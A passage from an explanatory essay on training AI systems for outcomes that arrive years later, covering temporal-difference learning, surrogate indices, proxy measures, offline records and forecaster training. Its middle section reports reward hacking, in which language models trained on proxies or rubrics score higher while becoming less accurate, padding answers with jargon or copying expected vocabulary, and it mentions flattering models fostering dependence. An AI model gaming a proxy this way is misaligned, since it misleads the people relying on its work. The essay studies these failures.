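Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, worked out where such savings come from. In their example, a shop wants to know which of 100 web pages sells the most. The direct method counts each page's sales. TD learning multiplies the share of each page's visitors who click through to the checkout by one estimate, based on all 100 pages, of how often people at the checkout buy. If each page has 1,000 visitors, 5% of them click through and 4% of those buy, the direct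 method has about two sales per page to go on, while the checkout estimate draws on 5,000 people and 200 sales.

In a simulated process with 120 steps and 2,000 recorded runs, TD learning estimated the value of one starting point with about a fifth of the direct method's average squared error. For the difference in value between two starting points, its error was up to 100 times smaller than the direct method's. The direct method's error in that comparison grew in proportion to the number of steps, while TD learning's stayed constant. In TD learning, two paths that reach the same position share one prediction for everything that follows, so any error in that prediction cancels out when one value is subtracted from the other.

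TD learning improves on the direct method only when at least two starting points lead to a common position before the end. Otherwise, the two methods give exactly the same answer.

### Where the predictions come from

In the table, the prediction rose from 10% to 13% when the company began charging customers. That increase is useful only if 13% is roughly right, and getting it right requires someone to have seen how companies in both positions turned out. Before the first company reaches year five, a value function that predicts 10% for every company at every moment passes every check that TD learning makes, because each prediction matches the next one. But those predictions contain no information about which decisions are good.

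This problem is easy to miss in the chess comparison because chess games end quickly. Sutton also mentions TD-Gammon, a program that used TD learning to play backgammon at the level of the best human players. A computer can finish a backgammon game in moments, so such a program can train on as many endings as it needs. A start-up adviser's value function also has to be trained on endings, or on a substitute such as early sales. So the developer has moved the five-year wait from training the policy to training the value function.

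Waiting once is still much better than waiting at every round. After the first outcomes arrive, the adviser can learn every day from changes in the predictions. But the value function describes how companies fared under the old adviser in the old market, and checking whether it is still accurate takes another five years.

A cleverer version requires less waiting. Statisticians estimate life expectancy by combining this year's death rates at every age, rather than following everyone born this year until they die. The developer could do the same with companies, recording how many one-year-old companies get through their second year in good shape, how many two-year-old companies get through their third, and so on. If 63% get through each of the five years, a new company's estimated chance is 0.63⁵, or about 10%. All the data is at most a year old. TD learning can combine pieces of different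 companies' histories in this way, so it is also a serious answer to the worry about drift.

This method requires companies of every age to exist already, so the developer would rely on records of companies that other people ran. It also assumes that a company's future depends only on its recorded condition, not on how it got there. Cheikhi and Russo show how this assumption can fail in the web-shop example. If one page attracts people who reach the checkout but rarely buy, the pooled checkout estimate makes that page look better than it is. Similarly, a start-up that doubled its sales with ruinous discounts might look the same as one that doubled them with a good product.

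A good developer would add the discounts to the description of the company's condition. But if the description included everything about a company's past, every company would be unique. There would be nothing to pool across companies, and TD learning would lose its advantage over waiting for the result. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how much of the past to include.

Patel also asked Sutton whether TD learning could take in enough information for someone to pick up a job. Sutton wasn't sure at first, then answered that an agent learns from everything it observes, not just from reward, and that this includes learning a model of what tends to follow from what. This is a good answer to the objection that a company's result carries less than half a bit of information on average, because a company's ordinary correspondence carries far more than that every day. An adviser could learn within weeks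 how customers respond to a price rise, but it would have to chain many short predictions together to predict the effect in year five.

### How errors build up along a chain

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested how well such chains work when data is almost unlimited. They used four difficult tasks for simulated robots, including rearranging eight cubes and walking a humanoid through a giant maze. The programs couldn't practise the tasks and learned only from recorded movements. The datasets ranged from 1 million to 1 billion steps, and the largest was 1,000 times the usual size.

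None of the four standard methods tested solved all four tasks, even with a billion steps, and all four failed completely on the cubes. Success rates often levelled off far below 100%. For one method, even networks up to 35 times larger, which took eight days to train, didn't master the tasks.

They used a simpler task, a combination lock with up to 4,096 positions, to trace much of the trouble to the chain of predictions. At each position, one of two actions is correct, and the other sends the player back to the start. One program corrected each prediction using the prediction for the next position. Another used the prediction 64 positions ahead, so information from the end passed through one sixty-fourth as many links. Both programs' predictions matched the later predictions they learned from about equally well. But the first program's predictions were much further from the truth, and they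 got worse with distance from the end. A small error at one link becomes part of the target for the link before it.

Shortening the chain also helped on the robot tasks. Looking several steps ahead improved results on many of them, as did splitting the policy into one part that chooses intermediate goals and another that works out the movements to reach them. SHARSA, a method that does both, was the only one to make real progress on all four tasks, though no method mastered all of them.

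These experiments support the claim that a long horizon is a problem in itself, since the data was plentiful and the simulated world never changed. They also suggest that the problem is at least partly one of method. For the start-up adviser, a value function updated daily would have more than 1,800 links between founding and result, while one updated quarterly would have 20. Fewer links mean less accumulated error, and in old records the longer links add no delay. In a company that is still running, though, the developer would have to wait three months for each signal.

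### Dividing up a result after it arrives

A developer who already has the final results can try to work backwards from them. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains a network to read an episode from the beginning and keep predicting its total reward. When the prediction changes at a step, that change becomes the step's immediate reward. The rewards still add up to the same total, so even a poor division of credit leaves the best policy unchanged, although it slows learning.

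The number of updates that ordinary temporal-difference (TD) learning needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps before the reward. RUDDER was exponentially faster on artificial tasks built to have this problem, and on Atari games it helped most where rewards came late. But its predictor learns only from completed episodes, so a start-up developer couldn't begin to train it until year five.

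Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, give a more general result about learning from totals. They compare "outcome supervision", where the data contains only each episode's total reward, with "process supervision", where it contains the true reward for every step. (Process supervision in this sense differs from process-based training, which relies on a supervisor's judgement.) They proved that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps.

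The method in the proof is simple. It looks for a rule that assigns a reward to each step so that the rewards add up as closely as possible to the known totals. It then fills in the missing step rewards and hands the data to any program that needs them. When totals lie between 0 and 1, the error in judging a new policy is at most a constant times:

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / n)

H is the number of steps, n is the number of finished episodes, M is the number of candidate rules and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio of how often the new policy makes a decision in a given situation to how often the old data contains that decision in that situation.

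Jia and colleagues showed that C only requires the data to cover each decision in each situation, even if no company ever made the whole sequence of decisions the new policy would make. This is surprising because the data had seemed to need to cover whole sequences, and 300 yes-or-no decisions have 2³⁰⁰ possible sequences, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The finding is a strong argument against the view that a single late result can't, even in principle, show which of many decisions were good.

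"Polynomial factors" can still be expensive. For a fixed error, this formula allows the number of episodes to grow with the cube of H, so ten times as many decisions could take 1,000 times as many companies. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) found that seeing only the total reward adds one factor of H to the number of episodes needed, apart from constants and logarithms, and that no method can avoid this in the worst case. With 300 decisions, a developer might need 300 times as many companies as one who could see each step's true reward. Theorists may consider that factor modest, but it would be a large expense for a developer paying $1 million per company.

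Both results assume that the total is a sum of separate contributions. Ren and Xie also studied tasks that succeed only if every stage succeeds, where the number of episodes needed can grow as 2^H. In the worst case, the old data comes from someone who chose at random between two actions at each stage. Hardly any episodes succeed, and a failure doesn't show which stage went wrong. Their bound requires about 260,000 episodes to do reasonably well with 20 stages, and about 270 million with 30.

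Start-ups are somewhat like this, because a company can do nearly everything right and still run out of cash. But human founders don't choose at random. If success takes 20 stages and one company in ten succeeds, founders get through each stage about 89% of the time, and there are plenty of successes to learn from. So the exponential result applies mainly to a learner that starts by choosing at random.

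### Many steps and many years

Developers are now working hard on the many-steps problem in language models. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, includes 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026. Much of this work responds to a shortcut that had become common, training without a value function. This shortcut gives every token in an answer the same credit, as *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) explains.

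Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the drawback in Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*. A model may take hundreds of thousands of actions on a problem and learn nothing until it proposes a solution. With a value function, it could learn as soon as it recognised that a line of reasoning was unpromising. He expected value functions to become useful again, but only to make training more efficient, since developers could get the same results more slowly without them.

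Value functions for long tasks are hard to get right. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) reports that as tasks get longer, a conventional value function gets close to random at assigning credit to single actions. Tan, Yang and colleagues' *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a newer method, in which the language model itself looks back over a finished attempt and judges which steps mattered. The method improved success rates by 7.7% on a simulated shopping task and 13.8% on household tasks in a text-based world, compared with a standard method that has no value function.

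*FOCUS* (2026) takes the more direct approach of returning to chosen points partway through a task, having the model continue from each one again, and checking how the new attempts end. The training program picks the points where extra attempts should most improve the value function. On a benchmark of difficult searches, this reached 55.4% accuracy, 7.2 points above the best alternative. It works because a computer can save a half-finished search and restart it. Nobody can return a company to its thirtieth month to try again, and even if they could, each attempt would take years.

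Value functions also let training continue while a slow episode is still running. In their talk *Scaling to Long Horizons* (2026), Ross Taylor and Chengxi Taylor of the company General Reasoning say that, in their experience, training usually still works with attempts from a policy up to eight updates old. If attempts took weeks, training would have to pause until they finished or use a value function's estimate of how each would end. They note that using the estimate introduces the value function's own bias.

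Better algorithms could remove much of the difficulty of assigning credit across many steps. They could help with a coding task that takes 100,000 actions but ends the same day, because each attempt produces a real result that can be used to correct the value function. But no method of dividing credit would help when a single share purchase takes ten years to judge.

The start-up adviser makes both kinds of decision. A change in price affects sales within weeks, and a decent value function can give it credit almost at once. But suppose the adviser suggests that two founders split their shares equally, and the split matters only if they fall out in year four. Nothing in the company's accounts changes before then, so the value function can predict the effect only if it has learned from companies that have already reached year four.

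## Short-term measures that stand in for late results

Most of what a start-up adviser does has some visible effect well before year five. Instead of waiting for the year-five result, the developer could reward the adviser for first-year sales, the share of customers who renew and the cash left in the bank. But it is hard to decide how much each measure should count. If a company doubles its sales while losing half its customers, the developer needs to know which change matters more to the year-five result.

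### Predicting the late result from early ones

In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) start with old records that contain both the early measures and the late outcome, and fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the measures. They then apply the formula to the early measures from a new experiment, without waiting for its late outcome. Their estimate of the treatment's effect on that outcome is the average prediction for people who got the new treatment minus the average for people who didn't. The formula is similar to a value function, but they fit it to completed records and use it to evaluate a whole treatment at once.

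In the simplest version it is a weighted sum:

predicted late effect = w₁ × (effect on measure 1) + w₂ × (effect on measure 2) + …

Suppose that among past companies, a customer renewal rate ten points higher was associated with a five-year success rate two points higher, and 10% more first-year sales was associated with a success rate half a point higher. If a new way of pricing raises the renewal rate by five points and first-year sales by 20%, the predicted gain in the five-year success rate is 1 + 1 = 2 points.

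The method needs two conditions besides a fair experiment. The first is surrogacy, which the statistician Ross Prentice set out in 1989. Once we know a company's early measures, knowing whether it got the treatment must not improve our prediction of the late outcome. In other words, the treatment's whole effect must pass through the early measures. The founders' equal split of shares breaks this condition because its effect doesn't show up in those measures.

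The second is comparability, which means the early measures must predict the late outcome in the new setting as they did in the old data. This can fail to hold when there is drift.

Hidden causes can also distort the weights. Founders with rich relatives may sell more in the first year and also survive longer, so old records would make early sales look more useful than they are. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how such hidden causes inflate predicted long-term effects. In a bad case, a change raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

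### A test over nine years

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside County, a randomised trial gave the programme to 4,405 people and withheld it from 1,040. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers fitted their formula to data on 13,725 people in three other places, then predicted the nine-year effect using only the first few quarters of data from Riverside. The table compares these predictions with those from the simpler method of assuming that the effect so far will last.

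| Quarters of data | Effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme got people into jobs quickly, but its advantage shrank later. As a result, after a year and a half the simple method's estimate was nearly twice the true effect, while the index's was almost exactly right.

But the estimate was badly wrong after one quarter, and no one could have detected the error from that quarter's data. The researchers checked surrogacy by testing whether taking part in the programme still predicted nine-year employment after they had accounted for the early measures. With one quarter of data, 5.2 points of the effect remained unexplained, compared with 0.4 points with six quarters. That check uses the nine-year results, so it could not have shown in advance that six quarters were enough.

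The estimate also depends heavily on the assumptions. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same six quarters of data are compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. The comparability assumption also failed a statistical test, although the discrepancy was only about one point. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results, so that researchers can reuse this one for the next job-training programme. That seems sensible for job training, but a start-up developer would first need someone to have run the equivalent long experiments on companies.

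### Early signals inside learning systems

Spotify faces the start-up problem with a shorter delay. It wants to recommend podcasts that people will keep listening to, so it judges a recommendation by how many days the listener plays the show in the 60 days after discovering it. A new show has no such record for two months. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts learning on the first day.

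For each show, the system estimates listening on each of the 60 days and tracks how uncertain each estimate is. It learns from older shows how listening on one day relates to listening on another, so a strong third day raises the estimate for the fortieth. To choose a show, the system draws one plausible value for each from its current estimates and recommends the show with the highest value. Shows with an uncertain future are therefore sometimes recommended, while clearly poor ones rarely are.

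The researchers fitted the starting estimates to 200 shows from late 2021 and tested them on 200 newer ones. Ten days of listening were enough for fairly accurate predictions. In simulations that replayed real listening records, the system did only slightly worse than a hypothetical one that had all 60 days of data immediately. A system that waited for the full result learned nothing for two months, and one that rewarded a return visit on day two accumulated regret at a steady rate. When the researchers replaced one of the 60 available shows every day, waiting for the full result was no better than using day two, and the new system had less than half the regret of either.

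Spotify then ran a two-month live test on its service, which had hundreds of millions of users. The test compared a simpler version of the method, which didn't deliberately experiment, with a ranking that learned only from complete 60-day records. For recently released shows, the simpler version led to over 50% more days of listening per recommendation. Across all shows, the gain was 7%, with slightly fewer discoveries.

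This is strong evidence that early signals can replace a late result in a real product. But the gains depended on old, complete histories. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the fitted starting estimates with neutral ones, the system did about as badly as the one that waited for the late result. Spotify had at least 2,400 listening histories for every show in its data, and each took two months to complete, whereas each of the start-up developer's histories would take five years.

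Physical-activity apps have far less data. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for ADAPT, a nine-month trial with about 75 people in cardiac rehabilitation, scheduled to begin in autumn 2026. Twice a day from Monday to Saturday, the system decides whether to send a suggestion to be active. Because the aim is for people to stay active for good, the reward is a weekly survey score of how they feel about exercise, which may influence whether they keep it up. Even this stand-in arrives only once for every twelve decisions. Suggestions can also become annoying, so the system separately estimates how useful each person finds the app.

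To choose a learning method, the researchers built a simulator from 28 people's data in an earlier 12-week trial and ran 200 simulated trials. The standard method did no better than sending suggestions at random. Only one version did better. It combined a bonus for perceived usefulness with a learned division of the weekly score among the twelve decisions, much as RUDDER divides a game's final score. Its advantage was small unless the researchers made the simulated suggestions more effective than the data implied. These results all come from simulation, so how real patients respond is still unknown.

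More frequent surveys would give such a system more to learn from, but they also wear people out. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) therefore treats each survey as an action whose harm comes later. The system it describes first decides whether to ask how committed someone feels to being active, and then whether to send a nudge. Gao, Xu and colleagues proved that asking can be worthwhile despite the harm, because the next nudge can fit the person better.

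### When the early measure points the wrong way

Online companies have probably compared more short-run and long-run results than anyone else. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most thought that a change that helps in the short run rarely hurts in the long run. In a Netflix review of 200 experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The paper also finds that the simplest stand-in, an early measurement of the outcome the company cares about, is often hard to improve on.

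That supports the use of proxies, although two months is a short time to count as the long run. The exceptions also follow a pattern, and several involve quality. Facebook switched off some of the rules that push down clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts appearing on their screens. After two years they were less active. YouTube made the opposite change and pushed down "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months.

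The standard warning about relying on short-term measures comes from medicine. After a heart attack, people with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, and in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, randomised only patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already been shown to suppress, so the proxy had improved in every patient. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs, had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. The drugs could provoke fatal heart rhythms, an effect that counting irregular beats didn't capture. Data on heartbeats alone would not have exposed this failure of surrogacy, however much doctors had collected.

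Regulators still rely on early measures because dying patients would otherwise have to wait for treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, on condition that the company later confirms a benefit. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff reported in JAMA in 2024 that, of 46 cancer drug uses approved this way and followed for more than five years, 20 (43%) had been shown in a confirmatory trial to improve length or quality of life. The other 26 had not necessarily failed, since some trials were unfinished and others measured something else. But tumour shrinkage is clearly a much weaker guide to how long or how well patients live than it might seem.

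### Why optimising makes failure more likely

CAST's doctors were choosing among a handful of drugs, whereas a training program searches a vast number of behaviours and reinforces whatever scores best. This makes it very good at finding the few cases where a measure is wrong.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example that can be adapted to the start-up adviser. Suppose sound plans have a true quality of 0.9, mediocre plans 0.6, and plans that buy sales with ruinous discounts 0.4. The proxy is 60% true quality and 40% early sales, on which the three kinds of plan score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. Their proxy scores are then 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64.

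Suppose that sound and mediocre plans are equally common and only one plan in a hundred is a discount plan. The proxy looks fine on ordinary plans because it ranks sound ones above mediocre ones. But the adviser drafts several plans and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

| Plans drafted | Chance of picking a discount plan | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.55 | 0.75 |
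| 5 | 5% | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 500 | 99% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Optimising for a proxy greatly improves the real result at first, but too much optimisation ruins it. The proxy score rises throughout, so the developer sees nothing wrong.

Researchers have measured the same curve in language models. Developers often train these using a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer. In a 2023 experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" model in place of human judges so they could track the true score during training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that the gold score rose roughly with the square root of how far the language model had moved from its starting point, and then fell. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds the pattern consistent across training methods and model sizes.

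*Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

The legal model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) did even worse. Training cut its accuracy on 320 test questions by 43 percentage points. It went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on four. Its answers also grew by 86 words on average and filled with citations and legal jargon, which made them look more like a lawyer's work even though they had become less reliable.

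An imperfect proxy doesn't have to fail like this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy which is too high by the same amount everywhere still ranks every option correctly, so optimising it does no harm. Harm depends on whether the errors favour behaviour that the search can find. In an experiment by Wahi that the paper cites, a change to a model's instructions raised a score for the quality of its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model was copying the expected vocabulary and had become no more precise at identifying defects.

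People find such gaps too. A participant in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe gave the example of a team that notices a pattern in its data: users active on day seven tend to be active on day 60. If the team then sends everyone a notification every seven days, it raises day-seven activity without creating the habit that used to produce it.

### Approval in place of a good life

Language models now give a lot of personal advice, and its most important results may take years to appear. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that current training rewards a poor substitute for those results. Raters choose on the spot which of two answers they prefer, and companies then track whether users come back, but neither measure shows whether the advice helped.

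Their clearest example is someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest who replies slowly. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer, and a rater would probably like it. Repeated for weeks, it can delay an honest look at the situation, but the training signal misses this harm because raters judge one answer at a time.

The paper cites one study in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice without any improvement in their well-being, and another in which flattering models made people more dependent and less inclined to help others. These findings are good reasons to doubt approval as a measure, but they don't show that a model trained on slower results would do better, and the paper doesn't report building one.

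One proposal is an optional mode with three possible training signals, each needing more resources than the last. The first scores single answers for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. The second is a value function for conversations. The third compares whole conversations by how people feel about them later, for example whether they regret how things went. Surveys of users who agree to take part could supply the data days or weeks later.

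Critics may object that such surveys would be noisy and intrusive. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is hard, but reasonably answer that companies already optimise for engagement, which affects people's lives in the long run without anyone checking how. Still, regret after three weeks is also an early measure of how a life goes. A person might feel relieved three weeks after leaving a job and regret it three years later. Replacing a very short-term proxy with a longer-term one is probably an improvement, but the same problem remains on a longer timescale.

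### How fast a developer can correct a proxy

Proxies don't have to stay fixed. When late results show that discounting companies collapse, the developer can refit the formula so that the adviser stops earning credit for discounts. Some systems already update this way. *DMRL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one for advertising at Kuaishou, a short-video company. The system predicts seven-day results from first-day signals, uses the prediction as the reward, and adds each experiment to its memory as the outcomes arrive. It also allows for the fact that the same first-day signals can lead to quite different results over the week in different groups of users.

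A proxy can get about 52 successive corrections a year if the real result takes seven days to arrive, and about six if it takes 60 days. The start-up adviser's result takes five years, so its proxy gets two corrections in a decade. Training is much faster than that. In *Better Call Reward*, the legal model's accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45. A corrected start-up proxy would have other weaknesses, which the adviser could exploit for another five years.

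Mistakes in drug approval can take years to correct. Of the 46 uses of cancer drugs that Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed, companies had withdrawn ten, and seven still had no final decision after a median of 6.3 years. Patients took the drugs in the meantime. Biology changes little in six years, so a late correction still applies. But Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that in digital health, the relationships between actions and results can change within a few years. Corrections there, as in business, may be out of date when they arrive.

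Stopping early would help, since most of the gain in the three-plan example came from drafting only five plans. But *Rubric Dropout* could identify the peak at step 240 because it had a gold score. The start-up developer won't have one for five years and has to guess how much optimisation is safe. A low guess is more cautious but produces a less capable adviser.

The developer can do better by tracking measures that are not part of the adviser's reward. Ruinous discounts may show up in the bank balance after eighteen months and in renewals after two years, well before the company fails. If those figures are worse than the proxy predicted, the developer can correct the proxy without waiting for year five. This works only while the figures stay out of the reward, because an adviser trained on them will learn to improve them too. It also works only for mistakes that have measurable effects early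 on. For the rest, Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment. They add that even a few would be enough to test a proxy, though building one from experiments alone takes many more than most companies have.

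## Past records and simulators as ways to avoid the wait

Thousands of companies have already succeeded or failed, and some left detailed records, so the developer can use those records instead of waiting through a new company's first five years. The developer can also build a model of the business world and have a computer simulate five years in an afternoon. Either way, the adviser can train on a late result instead of an early measure used in its place.

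Christiano thought it quite realistic to collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans, though he gave roughly even odds that results over useful periods would be too expensive to train on. If one plan in ten succeeded, the 10,000 outcomes would carry about 4,700 bits of information, ten times as much as the outcomes of the thousand new companies that cost a billion dollars. Christiano also suggested that a developer might get by with less data. A model that already understands the world may need only a little data on delayed results to select the right aim. The developer may also need only to train a predictor of those results, which is often easier than training the behaviour that produces them.

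### Decisions that nobody took

Offline reinforcement learning means learning from a fixed set of past decisions. Each record gives the situation, the action someone took, what happened next and any reward. A typical method uses these records to fit a function that estimates how well things will end after each possible action. The new policy then takes the action with the highest estimate.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system corrects an overestimate when it tries the action and gets a poor result. An offline learner can't try actions, and choosing the highest estimate favours actions whose estimates are too high. Suppose founders in some situation have 20 options, all of which really lead to success 10% of the time. If the records contain 50 companies for each option, the best-looking one will typically show a success rate of 18% or 19%, purely through luck.

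Estimates for rarely chosen options are even less reliable, and even an option with no records gets an estimate, because a neural network outputs a number for any input. The coverage term in Jia and colleagues' guarantee suggests that if one founder in a thousand took a certain step and the new policy always takes it, the developer may need 1,000 times as many records as if every founder had taken it. Developers usually respond by lowering the estimates for actions that are rare in the data. This prevents the worst mistakes, but it also keeps the adviser's recommendations close to what founders already do.

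### Reasons that the records leave out

People also choose actions for reasons that aren't in the records. Suppose that replacing the chief executive in year two always raises a company's chance of success by two percentage points. Without a replacement, 1,000 healthy companies would each have a 20% chance of success, and 1,000 troubled companies would each have a 2% chance. Boards replace the chief executive at 10% of the healthy companies and 80% of the troubled ones.

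| Chief executive | Companies | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced | 900 | 54 | 6% |
| Kept | 1,100 | 184 | 17% |

An adviser trained on these figures would conclude that a replacement subtracts nearly 11 points from a company, when it actually adds two. Training on data from two million companies would produce the same error. The developer needs to know which companies were in trouble. Language models help because they can read board minutes and emails as well as spreadsheets, but directors don't write down every private doubt.

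Failed companies also tend to leave worse records. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, note that journalists write less about a company once it has shut down. A program that generates questions from old news will therefore rarely produce one about that company's later revenue, although zero would be a valid answer. Old figures can also be revised. Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer show the original numbers. An adviser trained on the revised numbers would learn to avoid Enron from information that no investor had at the time.

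Ten thousand records from the same few years also reflect the same economic conditions, so they are less independent than they look. Paleka and colleagues describe a similar problem in forecasting contests. A forecaster in 2023 could guess the winner of the next US presidential election, base every forecast about 2025 politics on that guess, and have a good chance of topping the ranking. An adviser that told every founder to borrow heavily would likewise score well on records from a decade of cheap credit.

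### When the model knows how the story ended

Using a language model adds another problem, because its training data may include the result. If a developer shows it a 2008 plan for renting out air mattresses in strangers' homes, it will recognise Airbnb. Rewarding it for backing that plan mostly rewards recall, which doesn't help it judge a company founded this year.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows only partly works. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. They graded the answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The models did much better on events from before their training data ended than on later events, and the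 instruction removed 48% of that gap.

To check whether the later events were harder to predict, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data stopped in September, scored 0.204 (lower is better). On events that neither could have seen, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. Reading the models' reasoning wouldn't have exposed the leak. Models trained to reason at length made no reference to later facts in 98.8% of cases, a higher share than the other models, but they also had the larger gap.

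The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions, compared with 33% on politics, perhaps because people write far less about a company's quarterly figures than about an election. Records of obscure companies, with names and dates removed, may therefore be fairly safe for the start-up developer to use.

Sometimes a model can work out the answer just from the fact that someone is asking. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a time traveller from 2035 who already knows the answer asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because nobody could know it was no until 2040. At least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and 10% in another had this flaw. The start-up developer could easily repeat it. If someone asks in 2026 whether a company founded in 2023 will fail within five years, and the answer is already known, the company must have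 failed, because nobody could confirm that it had survived five years until 2028.

### Training forecasters on events that have already happened

Despite these problems, several groups have trained language models by reinforcement learning on the outcomes of real events. The model reads a question such as whether an event will happen before a given date, reasons about it and states a probability. The outcome is already known, so the reward comes at once.

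In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) combined questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, with synthetic ones. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) considered it too slow to wait for events to resolve, so in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* they had a language model write questions from old news articles. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes work from March 2026 by the forecasting company Mantic. In October 2026, Ye, Zhang and colleagues, in *AlphaBet*, and Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, in *Do Your Own Research*, went further and trained the model to search for its own evidence.

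| Work | Training questions | Time from forecast to result | Change after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 10,000 real, 100,000 synthetic | Random date before scheduled close | Brier score 0.215 to 0.190 |
| Chandak and colleagues | About 52,000 from news, 2,000 from a forecasting site | News stops a month before the result | Accuracy up 25 points for one small model |
| Thinking Machines | About 10,000 | At most 17 months | 38.6 to 45.8 out of 100 |
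| Ye and colleagues | 1,028 events, 3,965 forecasts | At most seven months | Accuracy 41.6% to 50.5% |
| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 | 7 to 90 days | Calibration error 0.185 to 0.128 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the probabilities a model assigns to events and how often those events happen. On Mantic's scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100.

The gains are real, but some of the comparisons make the trained models look better than they are. Turtel and colleagues averaged seven answers from a fairly small model and beat OpenAI's much larger o1, which scored 0.202 (lower is better), but Polymarket's prices scored 0.151. The model that Afifi and colleagues trained beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.254 to 0.256, but both would have done slightly better by answering 50% every time. The questions were hard, since the researchers kept only those that bettors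 considered undecided, but the bettors still scored 0.189.

Much of the work in these projects went into preventing leaks. Mantic and both October teams trained only on events that happened after the model's training data ended or after its release. Search needed separate precautions, because web pages change after their stated publication date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, and still got pages about US politics that ranked highly only because of the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Chandak and colleagues and Ye and colleagues therefore replaced live search with fixed monthly archives of news. Afifi and colleagues kept live search but blocked betting sites, removed results with late dates and had another language model check the rest.

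The training questions can also leak the answers. More than 40% of the questions Chandak and colleagues selected contained the answer, even though the researchers had told the question-writing model to avoid this. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the forecaster worse. Turtel and colleagues showed their model each question only once, in date order, because on a second pass it would already have learned what happened next.

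*AlphaBet* also found a way to learn more from each outcome. Its model forecast the same event on several dates, using only the news available at the time, and each forecast was graded against the eventual result. This raised accuracy to 50.5%, from 47.2% when training used a single date per event. It helped most with early forecasts, improving the Brier score by 0.072 when the result was more than two weeks away and by 0.017 when it was within three days. This version of the score adds up the errors over all possible answers, so it isn't comparable with the others. The start-up developer could do the same by asking for a forecast at the end of each quarter of an old company's life.

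None of these projects trained on anything close to a five-year result, and their best protection against leaks would make that hard. A company founded in December 2021 has its five-year result now. To train on that result without leakage, the developer needs a model whose training data ends by December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The developer could use modern methods to train a new model only on text from before 2022. That would be expensive, and the model would then have to learn about the past five years without losing what it had learned from the old records.

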